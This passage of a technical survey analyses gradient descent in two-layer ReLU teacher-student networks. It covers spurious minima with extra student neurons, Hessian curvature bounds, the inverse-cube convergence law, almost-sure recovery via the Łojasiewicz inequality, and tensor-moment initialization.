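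This seems to contradict Arjevani and Field, who prove that the family with one reversed student neuron remains a minimum when the student network has one extra neuron. The two papers probably just count reversed neurons differently. At the minimum for $k=8$ and $n=9$, two student neurons are anti-aligned with the same teacher neuron. Huang and colleagues would count two, while Arjevani and Field treat the point as a continuation of the family with one reversed neuron.

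The loss levels support this reading. Safran and Shamir's failed runs with one extra neuron had losses of 0.021, 0.018, 0.017 and 0.016 at $k=8$, 10, 11 and 12. Continuing this trend to $k=17$ gives about 0.012, which matches the level for two anti-aligned students. In the table, each level for 18 students is also lower than the level for 17 students with one fewer anti-aligned student. One would expect this if the extra student also becomes anti-aligned and slightly lowers the loss.

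On this reading, an extra neuron makes the family of minima with one badly fitted teacher neuron very rare but does not remove it. Minima with several badly fitted teacher neurons are more common among the remaining failures. This also explains the jump in average loss at $k=13$ in Safran and Shamir's runs. From $k=13$ to $k=17$, an extra neuron makes failure less likely, but the runs that fail end at a higher loss.

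Huang and colleagues also tested whether the old minima are stable in the larger network. They added a student neuron with zero weight, perturbed all the weights slightly at random, and let gradient descent continue. The weights returned to the minimum with 17 students but moved away from it with an extra student, as Theorem 8 predicts.

Their claim about the surviving minima is less convincing. They searched for low-loss paths between copies of the same minimum that differ only in the order of the neurons. At $n=k$ these paths crossed barriers, but at $n=k+1$ they report paths of constant loss and conclude that the isolated minima have merged into connected sets. This cannot be true of the minima that Safran and Shamir verified at $n=k+1$, because all the Hessian eigenvalues there are positive, so the loss rises in every direction. In the thesis, Huang instead finds that the paths drop towards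 the global minimum, in one case after small peaks near the end points. Huang treats the paths as exploratory because they depend on numerical settings, and takes the peaks as a sign that the surviving minima have narrow basins.

### Why the success rates differ

In another table, Huang and colleagues compare training methods at $k=17$, again with $10^4$ starts. Its figures for plain gradient descent differ from the ones above:

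| Method | 17 students | 18 students | 19 students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 13.25% | 64.18% | 77.50% |
| Gradient descent, output weights also trained | 13.24% | 67.91% | 99.48% |
| Student lengths fixed at 1 | 14.12% | 58.35% | did not converge |
| Student weights kept orthonormal | did not converge | did not converge | did not converge |

The paper does not explain the gap between 77.50% and 99.63% with 19 students. Unfinished runs are the most likely cause. The count by families covers nearly all runs with 19 students and puts only 0.36% of them at spurious minima, so the runs behind the 22-point gap probably did not end in one. Huang counts a run as successful only once its loss is below $10^{-3}$, and extra students slow down convergence near the teacher, so stopping runs earlier would lower the success rate even if the minima were the same.

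This does not explain the figures for 18 students, where the table of methods gives the higher rate. A third table has 57.50% of runs at global minima, 36.88% at spurious minima and 5.62% unconverged. With $10^4$ runs, chance would change these percentages by only about half a point, so the runs or the way of classifying them must have differed.

Safran and Shamir's failure rate for 18 student neurons was much lower, at 20.9%, with another 2.4% of runs ending at points they could not verify. At $k=12$ and $n=13$, their rate was 0.3%, against 5.74% for Huang and colleagues. The two groups agree closely at $n=k$ but not with an extra neuron, possibly because they decide differently when a run has stopped. Huang and colleagues accept a minimum when no overlap between weights changes faster than $10^{-3}$, so a run that is moving slowly past a saddle can count as a failure. Safran and Shamir's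 proof rules out such cases. The exact percentages for $n=k+1$ are therefore uncertain, but in all these experiments one extra neuron multiplies the success rate several times at $k=17$.

The two methods with constraints show that, with extra neurons, the loss can reach zero only if the students' lengths can vary. To reproduce the teacher, surplus students must either shrink to zero or share a teacher neuron with others, and neither is possible if every student has length 1. With 19 students of fixed length, the best loss was about 0.355. Huang and colleagues counted any loss below 0.1 as a success, so the 58.35% for 18 students does not measure how often training recovered the teacher.

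Keeping the student weights orthonormal prevents learning even at $n=k=17$, although the teacher's weights are also orthonormal. The final losses were mostly between 0.18 and 0.30. The same method succeeds with two neurons, but Huang and colleagues suggest that in larger networks, student neurons need to overlap for a while before they can separate.

### Two or more extra neurons

It is unclear whether any spurious minima remain with two extra neurons. In the count by families, 36 of the $10^4$ runs with 19 students ended at spurious minima. Safran and Shamir found none in their 1,000 runs, where that rate would predict three or four, and the probability of finding none is about 3%. The 36 runs may have started differently from theirs, or some may not have converged. No one has rigorously verified the end points of those 36 runs, as Safran and Shamir did for $n=k+1$.

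For orthonormal teachers, splitting a suitable neuron turns every spurious minimum with $n\le k$ and a total length of at most $k$ into a saddle, and adding one or two neurons does the same to the three symmetric families. These theorems don't rule out minima that exist only in the larger network, and such minima do occur at $n=k+1$. It is therefore still open whether some number of extra neurons removes all spurious minima for orthonormal teachers. For some other teachers, such as the three-neuron planar teacher of Zimmermann and colleagues, no number is enough.

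## Convergence near the teacher: curvature, conditions and speed

Extra student neurons make gradient descent more likely to reach the teacher, but they slow the end of training. With $n=k$, a student that starts close enough to the teacher weights approaches them exponentially fast. With $n>k$, the loss is almost flat in some directions and typically falls only like the inverse cube of training time.

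### The curvature at an exact solution

Let $n=k$, let the teacher weights be orthonormal, and let $w_i=v_i$. At this point the contributions of teachers and students to the diagonal blocks of the Hessian cancel, leaving

$$\frac{\partial^2 L}{\partial w_i^2}=\tfrac12 I,\qquad \frac{\partial^2 L}{\partial w_i\,\partial w_j}=\tfrac14 I+\frac1{2\pi}\big(v_iv_j^\top+v_jv_i^\top\big)\quad(i\neq j).$$

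Now move each student by a small vector $z_i$ and write $a_{ij}=z_i\cdot v_j$. The curvature along this movement is

$$\tfrac14\sum_i\|z_i\|^2+\tfrac14\Big\|\sum_i z_i\Big\|^2+\frac1{2\pi}\sum_{i\neq j}\big(a_{ii}a_{jj}+a_{ij}a_{ji}\big).$$

Only the last sum can be negative. The products $a_{ii}a_{jj}$ add up to $(\sum_i a_{ii})^2-\sum_i a_{ii}^2$, and $2a_{ij}a_{ji}\ge-a_{ij}^2-a_{ji}^2$. The last sum is therefore at least $-\sum_{i,j}a_{ij}^2$, which is at least $-\sum_i\|z_i\|^2$. This gives Theorem 2 of Safran and colleagues: every eigenvalue of the Hessian is at least

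$$\frac14-\frac1{2\pi}\approx0.091.$$

For two or more neurons, the smallest eigenvalue equals this bound, because moving $w_1$ by $v_1+v_2$ and $w_2$ by $-(v_1+v_2)$, both scaled down, turns every inequality above into an equality.

A loss is strongly convex in a region if all eigenvalues of its Hessian stay above some $\lambda>0$ there. Because the Hessian is continuous near the solution, this holds in a small ball around it for any $\lambda$ below 0.091. Let $W$ and $V$ stand for all student and all teacher weights. Integrating the curvature along the straight line from $V$ to $W$ gives

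$$\nabla L(W)\cdot(W-V)\ge\lambda\|W-V\|^2.$$

Along gradient flow, $\frac12\|W-V\|^2$ changes at the rate $-\nabla L(W)\cdot(W-V)$. The distance $\|W-V\|$ therefore shrinks at least as fast as $e^{-\lambda\tau}$, where $\tau$ is training time, and $W$ stays in the ball. In the slowest direction, reducing the distance tenfold takes about 25 units of time, regardless of the number of neurons or the input dimension.

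The number of discrete steps does grow with $k$, because the largest eigenvalue is about $k/4$ for large $k$, which makes gradient descent unstable with a learning rate above roughly $8/k$. Safran and colleagues used $5/k$ in their experiments.

Teacher weights that are close together slow convergence much more. For two teacher weights of length 1 at an angle $\alpha$, the Hessian formulas give a smallest eigenvalue of

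$$\frac{\alpha-\sin\alpha}{2\pi}\approx\frac{\alpha^3}{12\pi}.$$

It is 0.091 at 90 degrees, 0.0038 at 30 degrees and 0.0005 at 15 degrees. At 30 degrees, reducing the distance tenfold can take about 610 units of time. The slow movement shifts one student forwards along the bisector and the other backwards by the same amount. On inputs that activate both neurons, the two changes cancel. The share of inputs that activate only one neuron is proportional to $\alpha$. These inputs are nearly perpendicular to the bisector, so the squared error on them is proportional to $\alpha^2$.

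### One-point strong convexity near the identity

The convergence argument above uses the Hessian only to show that the negative gradient points sufficiently towards the solution. A loss is one-point strongly convex in a region, with respect to a solution $V$, if for some $\delta>0$ every $W$ in the region satisfies

$$\nabla L(W)\cdot(W-V)\ge\delta\,\|W-V\|^2.$$

This condition allows negative curvature in the region, as long as gradient flow keeps approaching $V$. The general bound for one neuron in the earlier section has the same form.

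In *Convergence Analysis of Two-layer Neural Networks with ReLU Activation*, Li and Yuan use the condition for $n=k=d$ and teacher weights near the coordinate vectors $e_1,\dots,e_d$. They call this an identity mapping because the weight matrix is the identity plus a small deviation. Both the teacher's deviation and the student's starting deviation must have a small spectral norm, which is the largest factor by which a matrix stretches a vector. The proof's bounds require these norms to be at most $1/100$ throughout training.

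Even this close to the solution, the gradient can point the wrong way. All the neurons are nearly perpendicular to one another, so each student responds to the others mainly through their total length. The gradient therefore contains a push along each student's own direction, proportional to

$$g=\sum_{i=1}^d\big(\|v_i\|-\|w_i\|\big).$$

With many neurons, small errors in individual lengths can add up to a large $g$, and the push can then be stronger than the pull towards the right teacher weights.

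The proof has two phases. In the first, $|g|$ shrinks exponentially, because all students lengthen when their total length is too small and shorten when it is too large. This takes at most about 0.4 units of training time for the loss $L$, during which the deviations stay small. Once $|g|$ is below 0.1, the loss is one-point strongly convex with $\delta\approx0.005$, and in the second phase the student converges to the teacher, exponentially fast if the gradients are exact. The theorem also allows noisy gradients, and guarantees that the expected squared distance to the teacher after $T$ steps is of order $\log T/T$ for a suitably chosen learning rate.

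The theorem covers only initializations where every student neuron is already close to a different teacher neuron. The spectral norm bound of $1/100$ keeps each student weight vector within 0.02 of its own teacher vector, an angle of little more than one degree. The distance between the full weight matrices can still be as large as $\sqrt d/50$, which exceeds 1 for $d>2500$.

The experiments by Li and Yuan suggest a much larger region of convergence. With $d=100$ and spectral norms of about 0.6, all five runs converged to the teacher. The same network did not converge from random weights without the identity. In another experiment, they constructed a student with 1,500 neurons at a distance of about 5 from an orthonormal teacher, or 0.13 per neuron. For about the first 15 steps, the negative gradient pointed away from the teacher weights, and $g$ fell while the distance hardly changed. The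 negative gradient then pointed towards the teacher weights. A large network can therefore lack one-point strong convexity even where every student neuron is quite close to its teacher neuron.

### Why extra neurons remove the convexity

When $n>k$, the global minima form continuous families because several students can share one teacher neuron. A function with such minima can still be easy to minimize. Safran and colleagues compare the loss with $f(x,y)=x^2y^2$, which is zero on both axes. This function is not convex near $(0,1)$, but it has two properties there that the ReLU loss lacks. Its curvature at $(0,1)$ is 2 in the $x$ direction, perpendicular to the line of minima, and its squared gradient norm, $4f\cdot(x^2+y^2)$, is at least a positive constant times $f$ near that point.

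Theorem 3 of Safran and colleagues states that for $n>k$ and $d>1$, every neighbourhood of a global minimum with nonzero student weights contains points with negative curvature. To find one, let two students share $v_1$, with weights $\beta v_1$ and $(1-\beta)v_1$, and turn both by the same small angle $t$. Together they still act as a single neuron, which now points slightly away from $v_1$. As at a split spurious minimum, moving them apart lowers the loss. If each moves by $\varepsilon$, in opposite directions within the plane of the turn, the second derivative with respect to $\varepsilon$ is

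$$-\frac{\sin t}{\pi\beta(1-\beta)}.$$

It is negative for every small $t>0$ and tends to zero at the minimum itself.

A different movement shows how flat the valley is. Take one teacher neuron $v$ and two students, each with weight $v/2$. Tilt them by a small angle $\delta$ to opposite sides, so that

$$w_1=\tfrac12 v+\tfrac12\tan\delta\,u,\qquad w_2=\tfrac12 v-\tfrac12\tan\delta\,u,\qquad u\perp v,\ \|u\|=1.$$

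The weights still add up to $v$. On inputs that activate both students, the output is therefore exactly right, and on inputs that activate neither, it is also right. Errors occur only in thin wedges between the two hyperplanes. The share of inputs in the wedges is proportional to $\delta$, and the squared error there to $\delta^2$. To leading order,

$$L\approx\frac{\delta^3}{6\pi},\qquad \|\nabla L\|\approx\frac{\delta^2}{\sqrt2\,\pi},\qquad \|W-W^*\|\approx\frac{\delta}{\sqrt2},$$

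where $W^*$ is the minimum before the tilt. A single student tilted by $\delta$ would have a loss proportional to $\delta^2$, since its output would be wrong on about half of all inputs.

These three expressions rule out two conditions that often replace convexity in convergence proofs. One-point strong convexity requires $\nabla L\cdot(W-W^*)/\|W-W^*\|^2$ to stay above a positive constant, but this ratio is about $\delta/\pi$, which goes to zero with $\delta$. The Polyak-Łojasiewicz condition, which would guarantee exponential convergence, requires the same of $\|\nabla L\|^2/L$. This ratio is about $3\delta/\pi$, so the second condition fails too.

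Theorems 4 and 5 of Safran and colleagues establish both failures for every $n>k$ and every global minimum with nonzero weights. They also rule out the natural fix of considering only movements of each student perpendicular to its own weight at the minimum. Such movements avoid the other minima in the valley but include the opposite tilts. The written proof of Theorem 5 states that the loss is of order $\delta$ and the squared gradient is of order $\delta^2$. The correct orders are $\delta^3$ and $\delta^4$, but the conclusion still holds.

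### What survives in most directions

Opposite tilts are a special kind of movement. For Theorem 6, Safran and colleagues let $n=mk$ and consider the minimum at which $m$ students share each teacher neuron equally. Let $g_{ij}$ be the displacement of the $j$-th student in group $i$, perpendicular to $v_i$ and of length at most $\epsilon$. Let $g_i$ be the sum of the displacements in group $i$, and $g$ the sum over all groups. The Hessian at the displaced point, measured along the displacement, is at least

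$$\tfrac14\|g\|^2+\Big(\tfrac14-\tfrac1{2\pi}\Big)\sum_{i=1}^k\|g_i\|^2-O(\epsilon^{2.5}).$$

The constant 0.091 from the case $n=k$ now multiplies the group sums instead of the individual displacements. The guaranteed curvature vanishes only if the displacements within every group cancel. Random displacements in high dimension almost never cancel, because those of different students are nearly perpendicular. The bound then gives a curvature of about 0.34 per unit of squared distance, apart from the error term.

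Convergence can still be slow, because the displacement does not stay random during training. Gradient descent quickly shrinks the group sums, where the curvature is high, and leaves the displacements that cancel. Near the end, the remaining displacement is therefore likely to lie in the directions that the theorem excludes.

Safran and colleagues conjecture, with support from experiments, that the error term is unnecessary and that displacements along the weights are also allowed. Their Theorem 7 applies to any function that has a smooth gradient and curvature of at least $\lambda\|g\|^2$ towards one chosen global minimum. If every step also moves all students by the same small random vector, gradient descent started near that minimum gets as close to it as desired, with high probability in high dimension.

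As stated, the theorem cannot hold for all such functions. The function $F(w_1,w_2)=\|w_1+w_2-v\|^2$ meets its condition, but both students have the same gradient and receive the same noise. The difference $w_1-w_2$ therefore never changes, so the students cannot approach a chosen minimum where it has a different value. The condition controls only the sum of the displacements. It could support convergence to some point in the valley, but not to a particular one.

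### A loss threshold below which training succeeds

Convergence does not require a squared gradient proportional to the loss. Zhou, Ge and Jin (2021), in *A Local Convergence Theory for Mildly Over-Parameterized Two-Layer Neural Network*, prove it from a weaker inequality, for a modified pair of networks:

$$\text{teacher: }\sum_{j=1}^k|v_j\cdot x|,\qquad \text{student: }\sum_{i=1}^n\|w_i\|\,|w_i\cdot x|.$$

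The absolute value replaces the ReLU, which ensures that at zero loss every student neuron with a nonzero weight vector points along a teacher weight vector or exactly opposite to it. Both directions give the same output under the absolute value. ReLU students can reach zero loss without this alignment when the teacher weight vectors are linearly dependent. Each student's output weight is also set to the length of its weight vector, which removes the kink at zero weights.

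The teacher weights may have any lengths between two positive bounds, and any two of them must differ in direction by at least an angle $\Delta$, ignoring signs. For teacher weights of length 1, Theorem 3 states that there is a threshold, polynomial in $\Delta$ and $1/k$, below which

$$\|\nabla L\|\ge\kappa L,\qquad \kappa\text{ of order }\frac1{\sqrt k}.$$

Below this threshold, the gradient is zero only where the loss is zero. The loss $L$ falls at the rate $\|\nabla L\|^2\ge\kappa^2L^2$, so $1/L$ grows at least linearly and $L$ is at most of order $k/\tau$ at time $\tau$. Gradient descent with a learning rate $\eta$ of at most order $1/k$ reaches a loss of $\epsilon$ in $O(k/(\epsilon\eta))$ steps. Neither the threshold nor the rate depends on the number of students.

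The proof constructs a direction in which the loss decreases. It first shows that when the loss $L$ is small, every teacher neuron has at least one student neuron within an angle of order $L^{1/3}$. A teacher neuron's output has a kink at its hyperplane, while the outputs of students with clearly different directions are linear on most of a thin strip around that hyperplane. These students cannot reproduce the kink, so the loss would be large without a nearby student.

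Next, Zhou and colleagues group the students by their nearest teacher neuron and show that each group's combined weight is close to the teacher's. They split the network's error into one part from wrong combined weights and another from slightly tilted hyperplanes. The second part is small when the loss is small, so the first must be small too. The first part's mean square is at least of order $\Delta^3/k^3$ times the squared error in the combined weights. The cube of the angle appears for the same reason as in the exact case with two close teacher weights.

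Finally, they move the nearby students in each group towards their shares of the teacher weight and show that the gradient has a large enough component in this direction.

The result does not transfer directly to $L$. Subtracting the best linear fit from a ReLU teacher's output leaves an absolute-value teacher, but this changes the training problem. A reversed student is harmless with the absolute-value activation but can be part of a spurious minimum of $L$. Any similar threshold for $L$ would have to lie below the loss of every spurious minimum. With orthonormal teachers and one extra student, the threshold would have to be below about $0.267/k$ for large $k$. Zhou and colleagues do not specify the powers in their polynomial, so we can't calculate from their theorem how low the starting loss must be in practice.

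### The inverse-cube law

For one ReLU teacher neuron and at least two students, Xu and Du determine the exact power of time. Opposite tilts again show where it comes from. If the two students start as mirror images around $v$, they remain so. The error in their combined length decays exponentially, after which their angle $\delta$ to the teacher follows

$$\frac{d\delta}{d\tau}\approx-\frac{\delta^2}{\pi},\qquad\text{so}\qquad \delta\approx\frac{\pi}{\tau}\quad\text{and}\quad L\approx\frac{\pi^2}{6\,\tau^3}.$$

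The tilt shrinks ever more slowly because the wedges that contain the errors become thinner. With one student, the angle instead shrinks at a rate proportional to itself. The next table compares the late-time formula for two mirror-image students with a single student that starts with length 0.1 at a right angle to the teacher:

| Loss to reach | Time with one student | Time with two students |
|---|---|---|
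| $10^{-3}$ | 5.7 | about 12 |
| $10^{-6}$ | 12.6 | about 120 |
| $10^{-9}$ | 19.5 | about 1,200 |
| $10^{-18}$ | 40 | about 1.2 million |

How much the extra neuron slows convergence thus depends strongly on the accuracy required. It only doubles the time needed to reach $10^{-3}$, the threshold Safran and Shamir used to count successes. Plain gradient descent on this loss would become impractical at the $10^{-18}$ that Sandbrink and colleagues required.

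To prove the upper bound, Xu and Du strengthen the inequality of Zhou and colleagues. They show that $\|\nabla L\|$ is at least a constant times $L^{2/3}$ once the loss is small and all student lengths are of order $1/n$. The earlier proof compared the student with an arbitrary global minimum, which could be far away. Xu and Du instead choose the minimum at which each student keeps its present share of the teacher's direction, which is within a distance of order $L^{1/3}$. Dividing a guaranteed decrease of order $L$ by this distance gives the power $2/3$. The mirror-image students attain this power, so no lower bound of larger order is possible in general.

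In all these cases, an inequality $\|\nabla L\|\ge\kappa L^a$ determines the guaranteed speed. For $a=\frac12$ the loss falls exponentially, and for $a>\frac12$ it falls at least like $\tau^{-1/(2a-1)}$:

| Lower bound on $\|\nabla L\|$ | Guaranteed loss | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|
| $\kappa L^{1/2}$ | Exponential decay | $n=k$, close to an orthonormal teacher |
| $\kappa L^{2/3}$ | $\tau^{-3}$ | One teacher, several students (Xu and Du) |
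| $\kappa L$ | $\tau^{-1}$ | Absolute-value networks (Zhou and colleagues) |

The stronger inequality also keeps student weights from reaching zero. It makes the gradient shrink like $1/\tau^2$, so the remaining distance that the weights move is finite and small, and student lengths of order $1/n$ stay of that order. If the gradient shrank only like $1/\tau$, the total distance could be infinite, and a student weight could reach zero.

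Xu and Du use this local result to prove convergence from small random initialization. The students first turn towards $v$ while they are short. They then grow at nearly equal rates until their combined length is close to the teacher's. Then the slow local phase begins. During the growth, the students repel one another and their angles to the teacher can increase again. One student's angle may grow because another's is large, so Xu and Du bound the sum over all students instead of each angle separately.

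Their Theorem 9 requires starting weights with a standard deviation of order $n^{-4226}/\sqrt d$. Even for two students, $n^{-4226}$ is about $10^{-1272}$, far below the smallest positive number that ordinary computer arithmetic can represent. Such a small scale is required because of the method of proof. In their experiments with a standard deviation of 0.1, the loss also approached the inverse-cube law.

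The matching lower bound, Theorem 12, shows that the slow decay is typical, not limited to mirror-image starts. It applies to gradient flow from the same small random starts if every student has a nonzero part perpendicular to $v$ and these parts do not all point in the same direction. In three or more dimensions, a random Gaussian start meets this condition with probability 1. Under these conditions, the sum of the distances between the perpendicular parts shrinks no faster than $1/\tau$, and the loss is at least proportional to the cube of that sum.

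Convergence can still be exponential from special initializations. If all student neurons point exactly along $v$, only their combined length needs to change. If they all have the same weight vector, they behave like a single neuron that trains $n$ times as fast. Similar slowdowns occur in other models. Xu and Du cite simulations of over-parameterized networks with the error-function activation, in which the loss fell like $\tau^{-2}$.

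### Several teacher neurons

Opposite tilts are possible whenever two students share a teacher neuron, however many other teacher neurons there are. Zhu, Liu and Cevher (2025), in *How Gradient Descent Balances Features*, extend the upper bound to $k$ orthogonal teacher weights of equal length. For length 1, their Theorem 2 states that after an initial period the loss is at most of order

$$\frac{k^{12}}{(\eta T)^3}$$

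after $T$ further steps with learning rate $\eta$. They do not prove a lower bound.

The theorem assumes that the student weights start very short and already partly aligned with the teacher weights. Each student weight's angle with one teacher weight must be at least a constant below 90 degrees, and its angles with the other teacher weights must be almost exactly 90 degrees. Each teacher neuron must also be the nearest one for between $n/(3k)$ and $3n/k$ students. Zhu and colleagues call the condition on the angles weak recovery. Random initialization does not satisfy it in high dimension, because a random weight is nearly perpendicular to every teacher weight.

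Even with this assumption, the first stage of the proof conflicts with the gradient formula. Under the formula, short student weights turn towards the average direction of the teacher weights, as in the two-neuron problem, but the proof states that each one turns towards its nearest teacher weight until the angle between them is small. With two teacher neurons, even a very short student weight that starts exactly along $v_1$ is more than 20 degrees from it by the time it has grown to many times its starting length. In Tian's simulations, student weights from such starts recovered the teacher only after separating again, which the proof does not describe.

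The analysis of the last stage is more convincing, because it assumes only a small loss and student neurons of similar length within each group. It combines the descent direction of Zhou and colleagues with the sharper choice of minimum by Xu and Du, and gives the rate $T^{-3}$ for several teacher neurons. In simulations with two or four teacher neurons, 12 to 40 students and $d=100$, Zhu and colleagues report loss curves consistent with this rate. Adding students shortened the early stages but had little effect on the final rate.

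## From local convergence to global recovery

A local guarantee applies only once the student's weights are near the teacher's. To extend such guarantees to distant initializations, theorists have proved that gradient flow avoids every stationary point other than the teacher, used a different algorithm to find an initialization near the teacher, or changed the student's width or the descent method.

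### Four conditions for gradient flow

Gradient flow recovers the teacher from almost every start if four conditions hold:

1. Every path stays in a bounded region.
2. Every path converges to a single point.
3. Every stationary point with positive loss is a strict saddle.
4. The starts from which a student weight shrinks to zero, in finite time or in the limit, form a set of volume zero.

The first two conditions ensure that each path has a limit. The fourth ensures that the loss is smooth at that limit for almost every starting point, so the limit is a stationary point. The third implies that this stationary point is either a global minimum or a strict saddle. Only a set of starting points of volume zero leads to strict saddles. A path that converges to the teacher's weights enters the region of positive curvature around them, and the local theory then gives how fast it converges.

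Li and colleagues verify all four conditions for two neurons and teacher angles up to 90 degrees. The first follows from a short calculation. Student neurons never have negative outputs, so the mean square of their sum is at least the sum of their mean squares, and

$$\tfrac12\sum_i\|w_i\|^2 \;\le\; \mathbb{E}\big[(\text{student output})^2\big] \;\le\; 2\,\mathbb{E}\big[(\text{teacher output})^2\big]+4L.$$

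The loss never rises along gradient flow, so the weights cannot grow without limit. This argument works for any number of neurons.

A bounded path could still circle forever around a ring of stationary points. To exclude this, Li and colleagues use an inequality due to Łojasiewicz. If $L_\infty$ is the limit of the loss along the path, then near any point that the path keeps returning to,

$$\|\nabla L\|\ge\kappa\,(L-L_\infty)^a \qquad\text{for some }\kappa>0\text{ and }a<1.$$

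The loss falls at the rate $\|\nabla L\|^2$ while the weights move at speed $\|\nabla L\|$, so the loss falls by $\|\nabla L\|$ per unit of distance. The inequality $\|\nabla L\| \ge \kappa(L-L_\infty)^a$ therefore limits the remaining length of the path to $(L-L_\infty)^{1-a}/(\kappa(1-a))$. Because this length is finite, the weights converge. The inequality has the same form as those in the previous section, but here $a$ and $\kappa$ are unknown. It holds for a broad class of functions that includes $L$ for any number of neurons, even at zero weights.

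The third condition is the two-neuron classification. Almost no starting points lead to a strict saddle, because the flow near a saddle is close to linear. A deviation along a direction with curvature $-\mu$ grows like $e^{\mu\tau}$, where $\tau$ is training time, so a path can converge to the saddle only if it never develops such a deviation. This fixes at least one coordinate of the starting point in terms of the others, which leaves a curved surface of lower dimension, called the stable manifold. For the two-variable function $g$ in the first section, this surface is the line $b=0$. Running the flow backwards from the surface gives the more distant starting points that lead to the saddle. These also have volume zero, because the flow over any fixed time is a smooth, invertible map.

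The saddles on the bisector form continuous families, and uncountably many surfaces of volume zero could together fill a positive volume. The standard proof avoids this problem by covering each family with countably many small neighbourhoods. In each neighbourhood, a single such surface contains every path that stays there.

In half of all random starts, the students have components of opposite sign along the splitting direction. These signs never change, so Li and colleagues don't need stable manifolds to rule out convergence to any of the saddles in this case.

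### Why a student weight almost never vanishes

The fourth condition takes the most work. Li and colleagues first show that the two student lengths never add up to less than their starting sum or $r_-$, whichever is smaller. At most one student weight can therefore vanish. Suppose it is $w_1$, and let

$$\psi(\bar w_1)=l(\theta_{11})+l(\theta_{12})-\|w_2\|\,l(\gamma_{12}).$$

This is the rate at which a very short student grows in the direction $\bar w_1$. The equations for the length and direction become

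$$\frac{d\|w_1\|}{d\tau}=\psi(\bar w_1)-\tfrac12\|w_1\|,\qquad \frac{d\bar w_1}{d\tau}=\frac{1}{\|w_1\|}\,\nabla\psi(\bar w_1),$$

where $\nabla\psi$ is the gradient along the unit sphere. As the student gets shorter, it turns ever faster towards directions in which it would grow. It can reach zero only by approaching a direction where $\psi$ is stationary and not positive.

Li and colleagues measure time in units proportional to $\|w_1\|$, which makes the equations smooth even at $w_1 = 0$. They show that the flow expands volume near all but two of the possible end points. If a set of starting points with positive volume stayed near an end point where the flow expands volume, the set's volume would grow without limit inside a bounded region, which is impossible.

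At the two exceptional end points, $w_1$ shrinks to zero while pointing exactly opposite one teacher weight, just as $w_2$ reaches the other. This resembles the single student that starts exactly opposite its teacher and shrinks to the origin. By magnifying the neighbourhood of these end points, Li and colleagues show that the paths leading there lie on surfaces of dimension at most $d+1$ in a $2d$-dimensional space, so these surfaces have volume zero for every $d\ge2$.

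### Recovery without a time bound

Theorem 4.3 of Li and colleagues combines these steps. In two or more dimensions, if the two teacher weights have length 1 and the angle between them is at most 90 degrees, gradient flow converges to $(v_1,v_2)$ or $(v_2,v_1)$ from almost every pair of starting weights, whatever their lengths. Gradient flow therefore recovers the teacher weights with probability 1 when the starting weights are drawn from any continuous distribution.

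The theorem does not bound the convergence time. Paths that start close to an excluded surface do converge, but they can spend an arbitrarily long time near a saddle. For the function $g$, a path that starts a small distance $b_0$ from the line is delayed by about $\log(1/b_0)$, so if $b_0$ is uniform between 0 and 1, the chance that the path is still near the line after time $\tau$ is about $e^{-\tau}$. A similar estimate for the student network would require the volume of starting points within a given distance of the excluded surfaces, which is hard to compute because the surfaces can bend in complicated ways far from the saddles. The unknown constants in the Łojasiewicz inequality are a second obstacle. The logarithmic escape time for small weights applies to only some random starting points.

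For orthonormal teachers with $n=k=6$, the third condition fails. The spurious minimum there attracts all starts in a small ball of positive volume around it, so recovery from almost every start is impossible. The first two conditions still hold, so the path converges unless a weight vanishes first. For $k=3$, 4 and 5, it is open whether the third condition holds. Li and colleagues prove the fourth condition only for two neurons.

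### How close a start has to be

Spurious minima do no harm if training starts close enough to the teacher. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2018), in *Learning One-hidden-layer ReLU Networks via Gradient Descent*, give a sufficient distance for any linearly independent teacher weights. Let $\sigma_1\ge\dots\ge\sigma_k$ be the singular values of the matrix of teacher weights, and define

$$\kappa=\frac{\sigma_1}{\sigma_k},\qquad \lambda=\frac{\sigma_1\sigma_2\cdots\sigma_k}{\sigma_k^{\,k}}.$$

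Both equal 1 for orthonormal weights and grow as the weights approach linear dependence. If the student starts within

$$\frac{c\,\sigma_k}{\lambda\kappa^3k^2}$$

of the teacher, for a small constant $c$, every eigenvalue of the Hessian of $L$ is at least of order $1/(\lambda\kappa^2)$ and gradient descent converges exponentially. For two close teacher weights, this eigenvalue bound shrinks like the cube of the angle, as the exact value does.

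The guaranteed distance shrinks even faster. With two teacher weights 30 degrees apart, both $\kappa$ and $\lambda$ are about 3.7, and the distance is about 530 times smaller than for orthogonal weights. With more neurons, $\lambda$ can grow exponentially in $k$. Even for orthonormal teachers, the distance is only of order $1/k^2$, and the chance that a random start falls inside the ball of that radius is exponentially small in $kd$.

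### Tensor initialization

Zhong, Song and colleagues (2017), in *Recovery Guarantees for One-hidden-layer Neural Networks*, find such a start by estimating the teacher weights from averages over the data. Let $y$ be the teacher's output on the input $x$. The method uses the moments

$$M_1=\mathbb{E}[y\,x]=\tfrac12\sum_j v_j,\qquad M_2=\mathbb{E}\big[y\,(xx^\top-I)\big]=\frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\sum_j\|v_j\|\,\bar v_j\bar v_j^\top,$$

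and their counterparts of degree three and four. These are tensors, which are arrays with more than two indices. The third moment is zero for ReLU neurons, because the linear half of a ReLU contributes only to $M_1$ and the absolute-value half only to moments of even degree. The fourth moment is

$$M_4=-\frac1{\sqrt{2\pi}}\sum_j\|v_j\|\,\bar v_j\otimes\bar v_j\otimes\bar v_j\otimes\bar v_j,$$

where the product of four vectors is the array of all products of their coordinates.

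For two orthonormal teacher weights, the second moment $M_2$ determines the plane they span but not the weights themselves, because $v_1v_1^\top+v_2v_2^\top$ equals $bb^\top+uu^\top$, where $b$ is the bisector and $u$ the splitting direction. The fourth moment does distinguish $v_1,v_2$ from $b,u$. For a unit vector $z$ in the plane, $(v_1\cdot z)^4+(v_2\cdot z)^4$ is 1 at a teacher weight and ½ at the bisector.

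The algorithm splits the data into three parts and proceeds as follows:

1. Estimate $M_2$ from the first part. Its $k$ leading eigenvectors approximately span the same space as the teacher weights.
2. Estimate $M_4$ from the second part, but only within this $k$-dimensional space. Multiplying it by a random vector along one index leaves a $k\times k\times k$ array.
3. Decompose this array into $k$ terms, each a multiple of one vector's product with itself three times. For linearly independent teacher weights the decomposition is unique, so each term gives one teacher direction, up to its sign.
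4. Estimate $M_1$ from the third part and write it as a combination of the estimated directions. The coefficients give the lengths and the missing signs.
5. Run gradient descent from the resulting weights.

Estimating a full $d\times d\times d$ array would take on the order of $d^3$ samples. By restricting the array to $k$ dimensions, Zhong and colleagues reduce this to order $d$, times a polynomial in $k$, $\kappa$ and $\log d$. The relative error of the starting weights is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of samples, so enough data puts the starting weights inside the ball.

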